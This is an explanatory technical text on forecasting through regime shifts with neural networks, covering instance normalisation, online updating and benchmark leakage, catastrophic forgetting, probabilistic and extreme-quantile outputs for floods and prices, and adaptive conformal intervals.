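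After an impulse, a detector can at most identify the odd value so that the model can leave it out of later inputs. A second sensor often does this sooner and more reliably. When an extreme event occurs within an unchanged process, there is no change to detect. A false alarm may then lead the forecaster to drop a correct model just before its rule would hold again.

Even when an alarm is prompt and correct, the forecaster has very little data from the new regime. After three observations, the estimate of the new level still has a standard error of 0.58 times the noise's standard deviation, and a network has to learn far more than one number.

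## Does updating the model during a shift help?

A forecaster who suspects a shift can respond without rebuilding the whole network. The mildest option is to rescale the inputs and leave the weights unchanged. A stronger option is to have a second network adjust the weights from period to period, and the strongest is to keep training the model on each new outcome. Stronger options can correct more, but they also do more damage if the shift turns out to be a temporary shock.

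### Rescaling each window

Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which Kim and colleagues published in 2022, extends the centring described earlier to the spread of the window. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write it as

$$\tilde x=\alpha\,\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}+\beta,\qquad \hat y=\sigma_x\,\frac{f(\tilde x)-\beta}{\alpha}+\mu_x$$

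where $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the input window $x$, and $f$ is the network. The learned numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made no difference in their tests, so the example below leaves them out.

Suppose a series runs 9, 11, 9, 11 and then jumps to 29, 31, 29, 31. The window holds four values, and the network has learned to forecast a point halfway between the window's mean and its latest value. The table compares this network with two forecasters that use the same rule but replace the window's mean with a fixed level. One uses the old level of 10, and the other uses the true level.

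| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Rescaled forecast | Old level | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 10 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 11, 9, 11, 29 | 15 | 9.4 | 22 | 19.5 | 29.5 |
| 9, 11, 29, 31 | 20 | 11.6 | 25.5 | 20.5 | 30.5 |
| 11, 29, 31, 29 | 25 | 9.4 | 27 | 19.5 | 29.5 |
| 29, 31, 29, 31 | 30 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 20.5 | 30.5 |

In the last row, the network receives the same rescaled numbers as in the first row, and its forecast is right again. The forecaster with the old level stays 10 too low indefinitely.

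The windows that straddle the jump have means between the old and new levels, so the forecasts are 7.5, 5 and 2.5 too low. Their standard deviations are also up to ten times the usual size, so ordinary swings almost vanish from the rescaled input, and any error in the network's output grows up to tenfold when it is converted back to the original scale. The step is still visible after rescaling, so a network trained on series with breaks could learn to discount the older values.

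Rescaling also discards the window's original level and spread. A reservoir that rises from 40% to 42% full in three days gives the same rescaled window as one that rises from 98% to 100%, but only the first can keep rising. Berthelier and colleagues describe the same problem for any signal that saturates. In finance, a calm month and a panic can look identical after rescaling, so a network can't learn that very high volatility tends to fall. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) also criticises the theory behind the method as contradictory.

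Whether RevIN helps depends on the data. Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST, a transformer, with different scaling methods and tested it on later dates. For day-ahead electricity use, its squared error was 20.6 with one fixed mean and standard deviation, and 8.5 with RevIN. On customers missing from the training data, RevIN cut the error from 23.6 to 0.9, presumably because customers differ so much in size. But on road traffic, RevIN raised the error on new sensors by 12 to 19%. Traffic levels differ little between places and periods, so RevIN removed useful information with little benefit.

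### Networks that adjust to each period

AdaRNN (Du et al., 2021) is a training method intended to prepare a recurrent network for change. It identifies the periods in the training record that differ most from one another, then trains the network to represent them similarly. The hope is that whatever these periods share will also hold in the future.

Duan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Distribution Shift for Accurate Time Series Forecasting via Hypernetworks*, let the weights vary instead. In their HyperGRU, one GRU reads a long stretch of history, such as the past four weeks. An attention mechanism condenses the result into a vector $v_t$, and the weights of a second GRU, which makes the forecast, are

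$$W_t = A\,v_t$$

where training fixes $A$. If one entry of $A$ is 0.8 and the matching entry of $v_t$ rises from 0.5 to 1.2, its contribution to the weight rises from 0.40 to 0.96. The second GRU can therefore respond to the same input differently in different periods, without any retraining.

The table gives the root mean squared error of one-step forecasts at one air-quality station in Beijing and for household electricity use.

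| Model | Air quality | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0502 | 0.092 |
| GRU | 0.0510 | 0.093 |
| AdaRNN | 0.0295 | 0.077 |
| HyperLSTM | 0.0278 | 0.075 |
| HyperGRU | 0.0285 | 0.075 |

The gains over the plain networks look large, but some of the baseline figures can't be right. At another station, the LSTM's mean absolute error is higher than its root mean squared error, which is impossible for the same forecasts. On four traffic datasets without this problem, HyperGRU's error was 5 to 14% lower than the GRU's. A graph network that also used the links between sensors did even better on the two datasets where the paper reports results for it.

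Both designs address a narrower problem than a regime shift. Duan and colleagues assume that the inputs change but their relation to outcomes stays the same. That may be reasonable for air pollution in an unusually cold month, but not for a new tax or a lockdown, which changes how people respond to the same weather on the same day of the week.

### Learning from every new outcome

To follow a change in that relation, a model has to learn from outcomes in the new regime. The simplest online learner has one parameter, a level $b$, which it moves a little after each outcome $y$:

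$$b \leftarrow b+\eta\,(y-b)$$

This update is a gradient step on the squared error with learning rate $\eta$. If the level jumps from 10 to 30 and $\eta=0.2$, the forecast misses by 20, 16, 12.8 and then 10.2. An online neural network takes the same kind of step on all its weights, which may number in the millions.

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* that ordinary gradient steps are too slow after a shift. Their model, FSNet, is a convolutional network in which each layer has a small adapter. The adapter converts a running average of the layer's recent gradients into multipliers for the layer's weights, so FSNet doesn't need a separate step to detect shifts. *OneNet* (2023) combines two forecasters, one focused on patterns over time and the other on relations between series, and adjusts each one's contribution to the forecast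 according to their recent errors.

Both models reported much lower errors than earlier online methods, but the way researchers tested them gave the models information from the future.

### Training on outcomes from the future

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand for each of the next 24 hours. At noon, its forecast covers 1 p.m. today to noon tomorrow. In the FSNet tests, the model then received the outcomes for that whole period, updated its weights and moved on by one hour. Its next forecast covered 2 p.m. today to 1 p.m. tomorrow, so it had just trained on 23 of the 24 values. In real use, the model would have had only the 1 p.m. outcome by then.

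One-step forecasts don't have this problem, because the single outcome is known before the next forecast. In a fair test of longer horizons, the model trains on a forecast period only after every value in it has occurred. *OneNet* included such a test in an appendix. Every method did worse, and with a 48-step horizon FSNet fell behind a plain convolutional network on some datasets.

Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, found that removing the leak raised squared errors by 107% on average. The table shows their results for 24-hour forecasts of electricity use and of load and temperature readings from grid equipment.

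| Model | Electricity, leak | Electricity, no leak | Equipment, leak | Equipment, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, never updated | – | 57.8 | – | 3.16 |
| FSNet | 5.7 | 6.1 | 0.69 | 3.08 |
| OneNet | 2.1 | 9.8 | 0.53 | 2.97 |
| PatchTST, never updated | – | 4.2 | – | 2.88 |
| PatchTST, plain gradient steps | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.66 | 2.09 |

OneNet has the lowest error on both datasets with the leak, but a PatchTST that never updates beats it on both once the leak is removed. On the equipment data, removing the leak also shrinks FSNet's advantage over the convolutional network that never updates to 2%, and FSNet does slightly worse than that network for forecasts 48 and 96 hours ahead.

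### What is left of the gains

Updating still helps in fair tests, but how much depends on the model. On the electricity dataset, plain gradient steps cut the convolutional network's error from 57.8 to 6.3, but PatchTST's only from 4.21 to 4.14. PatchTST normally rescales its windows with RevIN, which corrects level and scale without any training, so updating may mainly have made the same kind of correction for the convolutional network.

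Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, is meant to compensate for the delay before outcomes are known. It compares the newest window with the latest one whose outcomes are complete, and uses the difference to rescale the model's weights just before each forecast. They train this adjustment in advance on pairs of past periods drawn in random order, so it learns from many artificial shifts. With PatchTST, PROCEED cut the error on the equipment data from 2.88 to 1.74 at 24 hours, compared with 2.09 for plain updating. At 96 hours, it improved on a PatchTST that never updates by only 10%.

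*Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) reports that plain updating with delayed outcomes can make forecasts much worse. A linear model's error on 48-hour equipment forecasts rose from 3.39 without updates to 6.25 with them. On one-hour traffic forecasts, updating made the same model diverge, and its squared error reached about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.30 without updates.

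The proposed remedy, DSOF, updates two models at different speeds. The main model trains on random batches of recent examples whose outcomes are fully known. A small second network corrects the main model's forecasts and updates as soon as each new value arrives. It learns from that value and uses the main model's forecasts in place of outcomes that aren't known yet. DSOF lowered the linear model's error on the equipment forecasts to 3.08 and did better than the fixed version in most other comparisons.

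Electricity was an exception. Lau and colleagues tested seven models on it, each with and without DSOF, at three horizons. At every horizon, the most accurate of the 14 versions was a transformer that never updated, and adding DSOF raised its error by 22 to 25%. They suggest that settings chosen for ordinary training may not suit online learning.

These tests may overstate how much updating helps in practice, for two reasons. The models were trained on only the first 20% of each record and tested on 75% of it, whereas a grid operator would normally train on everything up to the present. The error without updates also varies widely between studies. For PatchTST on 24-hour electricity forecasts, it was 4.2 in Zhao and Shen's tests but about 17 in those of Lau and colleagues, so the second team had far more error to remove.

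More recent work often changes less of the model. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) corrects a network's predictions during use instead of retraining it. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) uses recent outcomes to adjust the forecasts of pretrained models, and reports an improvement in every experiment. Standard tests are also starting to account for the delay before outcomes are known. *Unmix Drift* (2026) lets its models update only after all the outcomes for a past forecast are known, and fixes all settings before the test begins.

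### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The electricity data in these online-learning tests cover 321 customers from 2012 to 2014, so the scores don't measure performance during the sudden change in demand in spring 2020, when lockdowns closed offices, shops and factories within days. Total demand fell and its daily pattern changed, so rescaling each window could correct the level but not the pattern.

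David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude found that, during the French lockdown, models that kept adjusting to new demand figures had clearly lower forecast errors than fixed ones. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down earlier, to anticipate the change in France. Their models were additive regressions, which have far fewer parameters to adjust than an LSTM, so the result doesn't show that a gated network would have adapted as well.

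A simplified example shows how much updating can help in such a case. Suppose normal daily demand is 100, and a lockdown lowers it to 85 for 55 days, about as long as the first French lockdown. The online learner is the one-parameter model above with $\eta=0.2$. The table adds up its daily misses, ignoring noise.

| Forecaster | Total miss during lockdown | Total miss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 825 | 0 |
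| Updated daily | 75 | 75 |
| Updated daily, outcomes arrive a week late | 180 | 180 |
| Updated daily, old model restored on the day lockdown ends | 75 | 0 |

Updating removes most of the error because the lockdown lasts much longer than the model takes to learn it. When the lockdown ends, the model has to relearn normal demand, which adds as much error as learning the lockdown did. If demand returned to normal within eight days, never updating would give a smaller total error. The last row is realistic for a lockdown, since governments announce the end in advance, although demand may not return to normal in one day.

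In *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems*, written during the pandemic, Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski (2020) discuss a recurrent network that Amazon used to forecast staff attendance at its warehouses. They thought human experts would do better than automated systems in a situation like the pandemic. They also expected another abrupt change after the pandemic, and warned that its effects would remain in the training data of later models.

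### How often to refit

Many forecasters avoid online learning and refit the model on a schedule. Amazon retrained its attendance model every week, which lowered the error by 3.9% on average. But a network retrained from different random weights can give different forecasts even when the data have hardly changed, so managers can't tell whether a new forecast reflects a trend or chance. Averaging the weights of several good versions from the same training run reduced this variation by 42%.

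Simple models take much less computation to refit. In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) tested the HAR volatility model on 1,445 US shares. It was substantially less accurate when they refitted it every two or five days instead of daily. They argue that infrequent refitting explains why some earlier studies favoured machine learning. One of those studies had refitted HAR only every 250 days.

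In their own comparison, HAR refitted daily had an average squared error of 0.425, compared with 0.451 for a random forest and 0.559 for a feedforward network. The comparison is uneven because the machine-learning models were trained only once and then used to forecast almost two years. Refitting HAR 460 times for one share took less than two seconds, while choosing and fitting the network once took about 25 seconds. HAR's speed is a practical advantage, but the test can't show which model would be most accurate if all were equally up to date.

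The loss from refitting every other day is surprisingly large. Audrino and Chassot recommend a training window of about 630 days, so a one-day delay replaces only one observation in 630 and should barely change the coefficients. The forecasts between refits may also have used older volatility figures, which would help explain the loss, but this is speculation. Kilic found, by contrast, that refitting quarterly instead of yearly barely changed how the models ranked.

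### Passing shocks and forgotten regimes

A temporary shock can also distort the attendance model's later forecasts. When one warehouse closed for a week, its attendance appeared in the data as a run of zeros, and the forecasts that followed were off by an average of 19 percentage points. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues then added a filter that marks a new value as missing if it differs too much from the previous week's forecast. This reduced the average error to 4 percentage points.

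Like the strict outlier filter described earlier, this one could keep the model from ever adapting to a lasting change. Amazon's rule was to stop filtering when an anomaly lasted too long, which required staff to flag long anomalies by hand.

A slower learning rate also limits the damage from a passing shock. For the one-parameter learner, the extra squared error after an impulse of size $\delta$ and after a lasting shift of the same size are

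$$\delta^2\,\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta^2\,\frac{(1-\eta)^2}{\eta(2-\eta)}$$

not counting the first miss. With $\delta=20$ and $\eta=0.2$, they are 44 and 711. With $\eta=0.5$, both are 133. In quiet times, the learner also adds $\eta/(2-\eta)$ times the noise variance to its squared error, which is 11% for the slower rate and 33% for the faster one. At $\eta=1$, the learner repeats the last value and doubles the noise variance, the same price as differencing.

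Even if a change is real, adapting to it can erase what the model learned earlier. In the one-parameter example with $\eta=0.2$, only 11% of the old level remains after ten steps. A neural network uses the same weights for many patterns, so training on the latest one can worsen its forecasts of the others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and try to prevent it with continual learning methods.

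One common answer is to mix old examples into each update, which also steadies the updates. On the 48-hour equipment forecasts above, a method of this kind had an error of 3.17, about half that of plain updating. But DSOF keeps only recent examples, so it does little to preserve what the model learned from a regime that ended long ago.

FSNet stores past adjustments instead of past data, keeping 32 sets of multipliers in a memory for each layer. When a layer's recent gradients point sharply against their longer-run average, which suggests a change, FSNet retrieves the two most similar sets and blends them with the current one. Pham and colleagues tested this on an artificial series that switched abruptly between regimes, some of which came back. For one-step forecasts, where no leak is possible, the memory lowered squared error by 20%. It made almost no difference when the changes were gradual.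 The regimes differed only in how strongly each value depended on the last, so the test gives little evidence about jumps in level.

*Making Good on LSTMs' Unfulfilled Promise* (Philps, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2019) describes a system that stores whole models. When the current model's error spikes, the system saves a copy of it with a description of its training data, then trains a new one. Each forecast averages the forecasts of the current and saved models, giving more weight to models whose training data resemble today's inputs. Because this comparison needs only inputs, an old model can regain influence before any outcome from the returning regime is available.

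Philps and colleagues used the system to pick shares in emerging markets from 2006 to 2017. With the best measure of similarity, the stored models added 5.9 percentage points to an LSTM portfolio's annual return. The LSTM with the stored models still earned only 0.9% a year before trading costs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best version with a feedforward network earned 3.6%, and it trained each model on just one year of data, while the LSTM used the whole history. They conclude that stored models work better with the simpler network.

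*Disentangling Long-Short Term State Under Unknown Interventions for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats some forgetting as useful. Its model keeps separate long-term and short-term states. It is trained to preserve the long-term state and to drop short-term dependencies that an outside intervention has interrupted. The model outperformed existing online methods on several benchmarks. But when a lockdown begins, the data don't show which habits will return, so such a model can still discard some that do.

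## Do the model's stated uncertainties give warning?

Changepoint alarms and online updates both react to errors the model has already made. To warn of an event before it happens, a forecast has to show that an extreme outcome has become more likely, which a single predicted value can't do. Engineers can train a recurrent network to output a probability distribution, or they can put an interval around an ordinary forecast and set its width from recent errors. The usual check for both is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals.

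### From one number to a distribution

An LSTM needs only a new output layer and loss to forecast a distribution. In *The need for uncertainty*, Baste and colleagues tried three such layers on the 196 Swiss catchments from their design-storm study.

A mixture density network adds up several simple curves:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k a_k(x)\,f\big(y;\theta_k(x)\big)$$

The weights $a_k$ sum to 1, and $\theta_k$ holds the parameters of curve $k$. Baste and colleagues used three asymmetric Laplace curves, which have a sharp peak and can lean to one side. Each has a location, a scale and an asymmetry, so the layer outputs 12 numbers a day, including the three weights. Training raises the density that the mixture gives to the observed flows.

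Another layer outputs only the location $\mu$ and scale $s$ of a logistic curve, which looks like a normal curve with heavier tails. Its quantile at level $p$ is

$$Q(p)=\mu+s\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\mu=20$ mm a day and $s=4$, the 95th percentile is 31.8 mm and the 99th is 38.4 mm. Two storms of different kinds can have the same central forecast but different upper percentiles if one kind was harder to predict in training.

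The remaining design predicts quantiles directly. It is trained on the quantile loss, the same lopsided penalty used to train the value-at-risk LSTM. The Swiss version outputs 13 coefficients of a polynomial that gives every quantile.

### What the upper percentiles caught in Switzerland

The Swiss training data contain 27 days with about 100 mm of rain, but the river's flow rose above 40 mm a day on only six of those occasions. A network that forecasts the conditional mean has to predict a flow between the smaller and larger outcomes, whereas one that forecasts a distribution can give the large flood a probability of about one in five.

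Baste and colleagues examined the highest 0.1% of flows in the test years, or 1,233 values. The ordinary LSTM's predictions were too low for about 94% of them, with a mean shortfall of about 21 mm a day. The logistic version's 99th percentile reached the observed flow in about 67% of cases. In an October flood on the Saltina, a small alpine river, the flow peaked at 87 mm a day. The ordinary LSTM predicted 50 mm, while the logistic version's 99th percentile was 2 mm above the peak.

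Judging forecasts only on the highest observed flows again favours high forecasts, and a 99th percentile is high by design. Flows exceeded it in a third of these cases, but that doesn't prove overconfidence either, since flows should exceed even a well-calibrated 99th percentile on 1% of days, ten times as many days as the top 0.1%. Better evidence comes from all days together, where about twice as many flows as expected fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles, so the model did understate the chance of high flows.

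The distributions did not improve average accuracy. Median efficiency was 0.87 for the ordinary LSTM and between 0.77 and 0.83 for the means of the three distributions. The mixture also gave some probability to impossible flows, and in one case its 1st percentile was −95 mm a day.

A flood office has to turn the predicted distribution into a decision. Baste and colleagues compared three ways of assigning each flood a severity: using the ordinary LSTM's forecast, always using the distribution's 99th percentile, and using a percentile chosen by a second network trained with reinforcement learning.

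| Floods and method | Right severity | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 years, ordinary LSTM | 337 | 941 | 25 |
| 2 to 10 years, 99th percentile | 704 | 338 | 261 |
| 2 to 10 years, learned choice | 605 | 566 | 132 |
| 10 to 100 years, ordinary LSTM | 21 | 107 | 11 |
| 10 to 100 years, 99th percentile | 35 | 54 | 50 |
| 10 to 100 years, learned choice | 22 | 83 | 34 |

The fixed 99th percentile did better than the learned choice in both classes when judged by the training reward, which penalized forecasts that were too low but not those that were too high. The paper nevertheless concludes that the learned choice outperformed the fixed percentile. The learned choice was nearly constant, since the network picked the 95th percentile most of the time.

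The last column, which the paper calls false alarms, seems to count real floods whose severity the forecast overstated, because the three counts add up to the same number of floods for every method (1,303 and 139). The table omits warnings on days without a flood, which are probably the main drawback of relying on a 99th percentile.

### A tail for floods beyond the record

The quantile loss is of little use at levels so high that hardly any training outcome exceeds them. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, get around this by combining a recurrent network with extreme value theory. One LSTM learns the 80th percentile of tomorrow's flow with the quantile loss. A second LSTM looks only at days when the flow exceeded that percentile, and learns the scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ of a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard curve for excesses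 over a high threshold. Any higher quantile then follows from

$$Q(p)=Q(0.8)+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{0.2}{1-p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

The LSTM's outputs are still bounded, but if $\xi$ is positive, the quantile grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so those bounds no longer limit how large a flood the forecast can allow for.

The extrapolation is sensitive to the shape. The table assumes an 80th percentile of 200 cubic metres per second and a scale of 30.

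| Shape $\xi$ | 99th percentile | Level with a 1 in 36,500 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 305 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 323 | 939 |

A few years of data are enough to check the 99th percentile, but the level in the last column corresponds to one day in a hundred years, and a small error in $\xi$ changes that level by half.

Pasche and Engelke trained the model on the river Aare at Bern from 1930 to 1958 and ran it until 2014 without retraining. Its inputs were ten days of flow at two gauges and rain at six stations. On 21 August 2005, the day before the river passed its 100-year level, the forecast chance of that happening was 920 times the long-run chance of about one day in 36,500, but still only about 2.5%.

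One suggested warning rule is to raise an alarm whenever the chance is 100 times its usual value. This would have given timely warning of all four episodes above the 100-year level in the test period, at a rate of 1.3 warnings a year. That is about 74 warnings for four episodes over 57 years, which may be acceptable for a city but is far from predicting floods reliably.

Extreme flows at Bern rose in the 1990s for reasons the Swiss authorities could not clearly identify, and the river exceeded the old 100-year level several times from 1999 on. The model was trained on data from before the change, yet its quantiles stayed fairly accurate, though slightly too many flows exceeded them. This is probably because its inputs included recent rain and river levels, which reflected much of the change.

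### A bubble that will grow or burst

Some situations have two likely outcomes with little in between, such as the traffic transitions that pretrained models covered poorly with a single range. A mixture distribution can instead put one peak on each outcome.

*Time Series Forecasting in the Presence of Explosive Bubbles* (Peignon, Rossi and Thomas, 2026) tested this on artificial series that grow by about 11% a step and then collapse. Its feedforward network forecasts a mixture of two skewed Student-t distributions, which have heavy tails. A recurrent network could use the same output layer. When the forecast had two peaks, the paper gave an interval around each. In these cases, point forecasts from other models had errors several times larger than elsewhere.

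The paper reports that the 95% intervals had 90 to 95% coverage in the two-peaked cases, but its table includes values as low as 84%. The crash probabilities were often too low as well. When the network gave a 10 to 20% chance that the bubble would burst within three steps, 24 to 45% of bubbles burst in that time, depending on how heavy-tailed the series was.

Better training could make the model's stated probability of a burst more accurate, but it could not show when the burst will happen. In this kind of series, a very large bubble in theory has the same chance of bursting whatever its size. For the middle setting in the experiment, that chance is about 36% within three steps. A perfect forecaster would give this same figure at every step until the bubble burst.

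### Intervals that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction sets intervals from a model's past errors, so it works with any network. A forecaster might keep the last 100 absolute errors and use the 90th smallest as the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among those 100, the interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time. A regime shift breaks this condition, because the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones.

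Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the target move. If $\alpha$ is the desired share of misses and $\alpha_t$ the level used at step $t$, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The interval uses the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. The table follows three misses in a row.

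| Step | $\alpha_t$ | Quantile of past errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | none, so the interval is infinite | hit |

No past error is large enough for a level above 100%, so the method gives an interval that contains every possible value. The interval stays infinite for seven steps, until the hits have brought $\alpha_t$ back to zero. With the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, $\gamma=0.005$, it would take 23 misses in a row to push the level above 100%.

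The infinite intervals are also what makes the method's guarantee work. An infinite interval can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$, and by a similar argument it never rises above $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates then shows that, for a start at $\alpha_1=0.1$,

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t-0.1\right|\le\frac{0.9+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

This guarantee holds for any series, even one designed to defeat the method. Over 1,000 steps with $\gamma=0.05$, the share of misses must lie within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. With $\gamma=0.005$, the bound is 18.1 points, so the more stable setting has a much weaker guarantee.

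### Why the average can be right and the crisis wrong

The coverage guarantee doesn't restrict when the misses occur. If the intervals miss on all 100 crisis days and on none of 900 calm days, coverage is still exactly 90%. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* that giving an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty one otherwise would also achieve 90% coverage.

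At the first step of an unforeseen shift, the method has no misses from the new regime to react to. A long calm beforehand can make this worse. In the example, 20 hits in a row raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.2, so the interval's target coverage is only 80% when the shift arrives.

The adaptive method still clearly outperforms a fixed one after the shift begins. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that, in simulations with an abrupt shift, coverage fell to about 84% with ordinary conformal intervals but stayed close to 90% with adaptive ones.

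### Share volatility and French electricity prices

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the daily volatility of individual shares, using a GARCH model that they refitted on the last 1,250 days. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fixed conformal intervals failed in the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive intervals kept coverage near 90%. They report good results for the adaptive method on all 12 shares.

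The researchers measured coverage over 500 days at a time. Ninety per cent coverage allows 50 misses in such a period, and all of them could fall in ten weeks of panic without changing the average. Coverage also depended partly on GARCH, because the researchers divided each error by the variance GARCH predicted before computing the intervals. Without that division, coverage swung much further from the target.

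Dutot and colleagues studied a harder period, French electricity prices in 2020 and 2021. Prices rose sharply and became more volatile from September 2021. Two of their five kinds of model reached the intended coverage before then, but none did afterwards. A basic conformal correction didn't restore it. Coverage improved when the correction used past errors from models retrained up to the day before each forecast, so that the errors reflected how the current model would perform. An adaptive version improved coverage further but still fell short of the target.

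Combining many models online, with more weight on those that had recently done well, helped most. In October 2021 the weights became almost equal because all the models were doing badly and none was more reliable than the others. None of the models was recurrent, and the study did not examine the price peaks separately.

### An LSTM that missed the price spikes

Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, did examine the peaks. They used an LSTM trained on the quantile loss to forecast British day-ahead prices for every hour of 2025, and compared it with a quantile forest, an ensemble of decision trees that builds its distribution from past prices in similar conditions. They also tried a conformal correction based on the last 60 days of errors, and a weighted combination of the LSTM, the forest and a linear model. The table shows the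 results for 90% intervals.

| Forecast | Coverage, all hours | Coverage above £200 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.5% | 12% | £32.5 |
| LSTM with conformal correction | 90.0% | 19% | £34.1 |
| Quantile forest | 91.7% | 71% | £36.6 |
| Combination | 90.0% | 65% | £32.8 |

The LSTM's intervals had almost perfect overall coverage but missed most of the spikes. The correction moved the bounds by the same amount for every hour of a day, so it could not make the interval wide before a spike and narrow at other times. The update rule of Gibbs and Candès, which the correction did not use, has the same limitation because it also adjusts the intervals without using the next hour's conditions.

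As with the traffic forecasts, a well-calibrated 90% interval could have missed every spike, since only 52 of the 8,759 hours had prices above £200 and such an interval can leave about 438 hours above its upper end. But the intervals were also scored over every hour by adding a penalty for misses to their width, so lower is better. The LSTM scored 51.2, the forest 47.8 and the combination 44.1. Better warning was therefore possible with nearly the same average width. The forest also has a limit, since it can't forecast a price above the highest in its training window.

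### Faster feedback

Most successors are designed to avoid the awkward choice of $\gamma$. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) runs the update with several step sizes at once and combines their intervals according to recent performance. Dutot and colleagues used this adaptive version. SAOCP regularly starts new copies of the update, so that some have no memory of the old regime. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents another attempt to shorten the delay.

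Developers have also begun to build the feedback into forecasting tools. *EnergyMamba* (2026), an energy-demand model, uses a rule of this kind and scales the errors by the predicted interval width, so uncertain hours get larger corrections. *conformalForecast* (2026), a software package, adds intervals to the point forecasts that Australia's electricity market operator publishes for the coming hour, and updates the intervals as new prices arrive.

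### Deciding before the event

An operator who must act beforehand can weigh even a low probability against the costs, as in the ten-storm example. At Bern, a 2.5% chance of a flood justified precautions if a flood without them would cost more than about 40 times as much as the precautions. The example rule, which raises an alarm at 100 times the usual chance, makes sense only if the flood would cost at least 365 times as much as the precautions.

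A flood probability is useful because it changes daily with the rain and the river. When a shift has no warning sign, the stated probability can't rise beforehand. If a series jumps to a new level once every 250 steps on average, a well-calibrated 99% prediction interval can miss every jump. An interval that includes the jumps has to be wide all the time, so it can't show when one is coming. It may still help in setting a permanent safety margin, such as a bank's capital reserve or the height of a dam.

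Adaptive intervals suit decisions that people can revise after the first few misses. For example, a grid operator can hold more spare capacity for the rest of a crisis, as long as the interval is finite. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), which studied electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, advises operators not to rely on overall coverage when they set reserves. They should first check how often and by how much demand has exceeded the upper bound in high-demand periods.

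An extreme forecast also helps only if people believe it. Pasche and Engelke report that the official warnings in August 2005 came too late, mainly because the forecasters on duty did not trust the rainfall amounts their models predicted.
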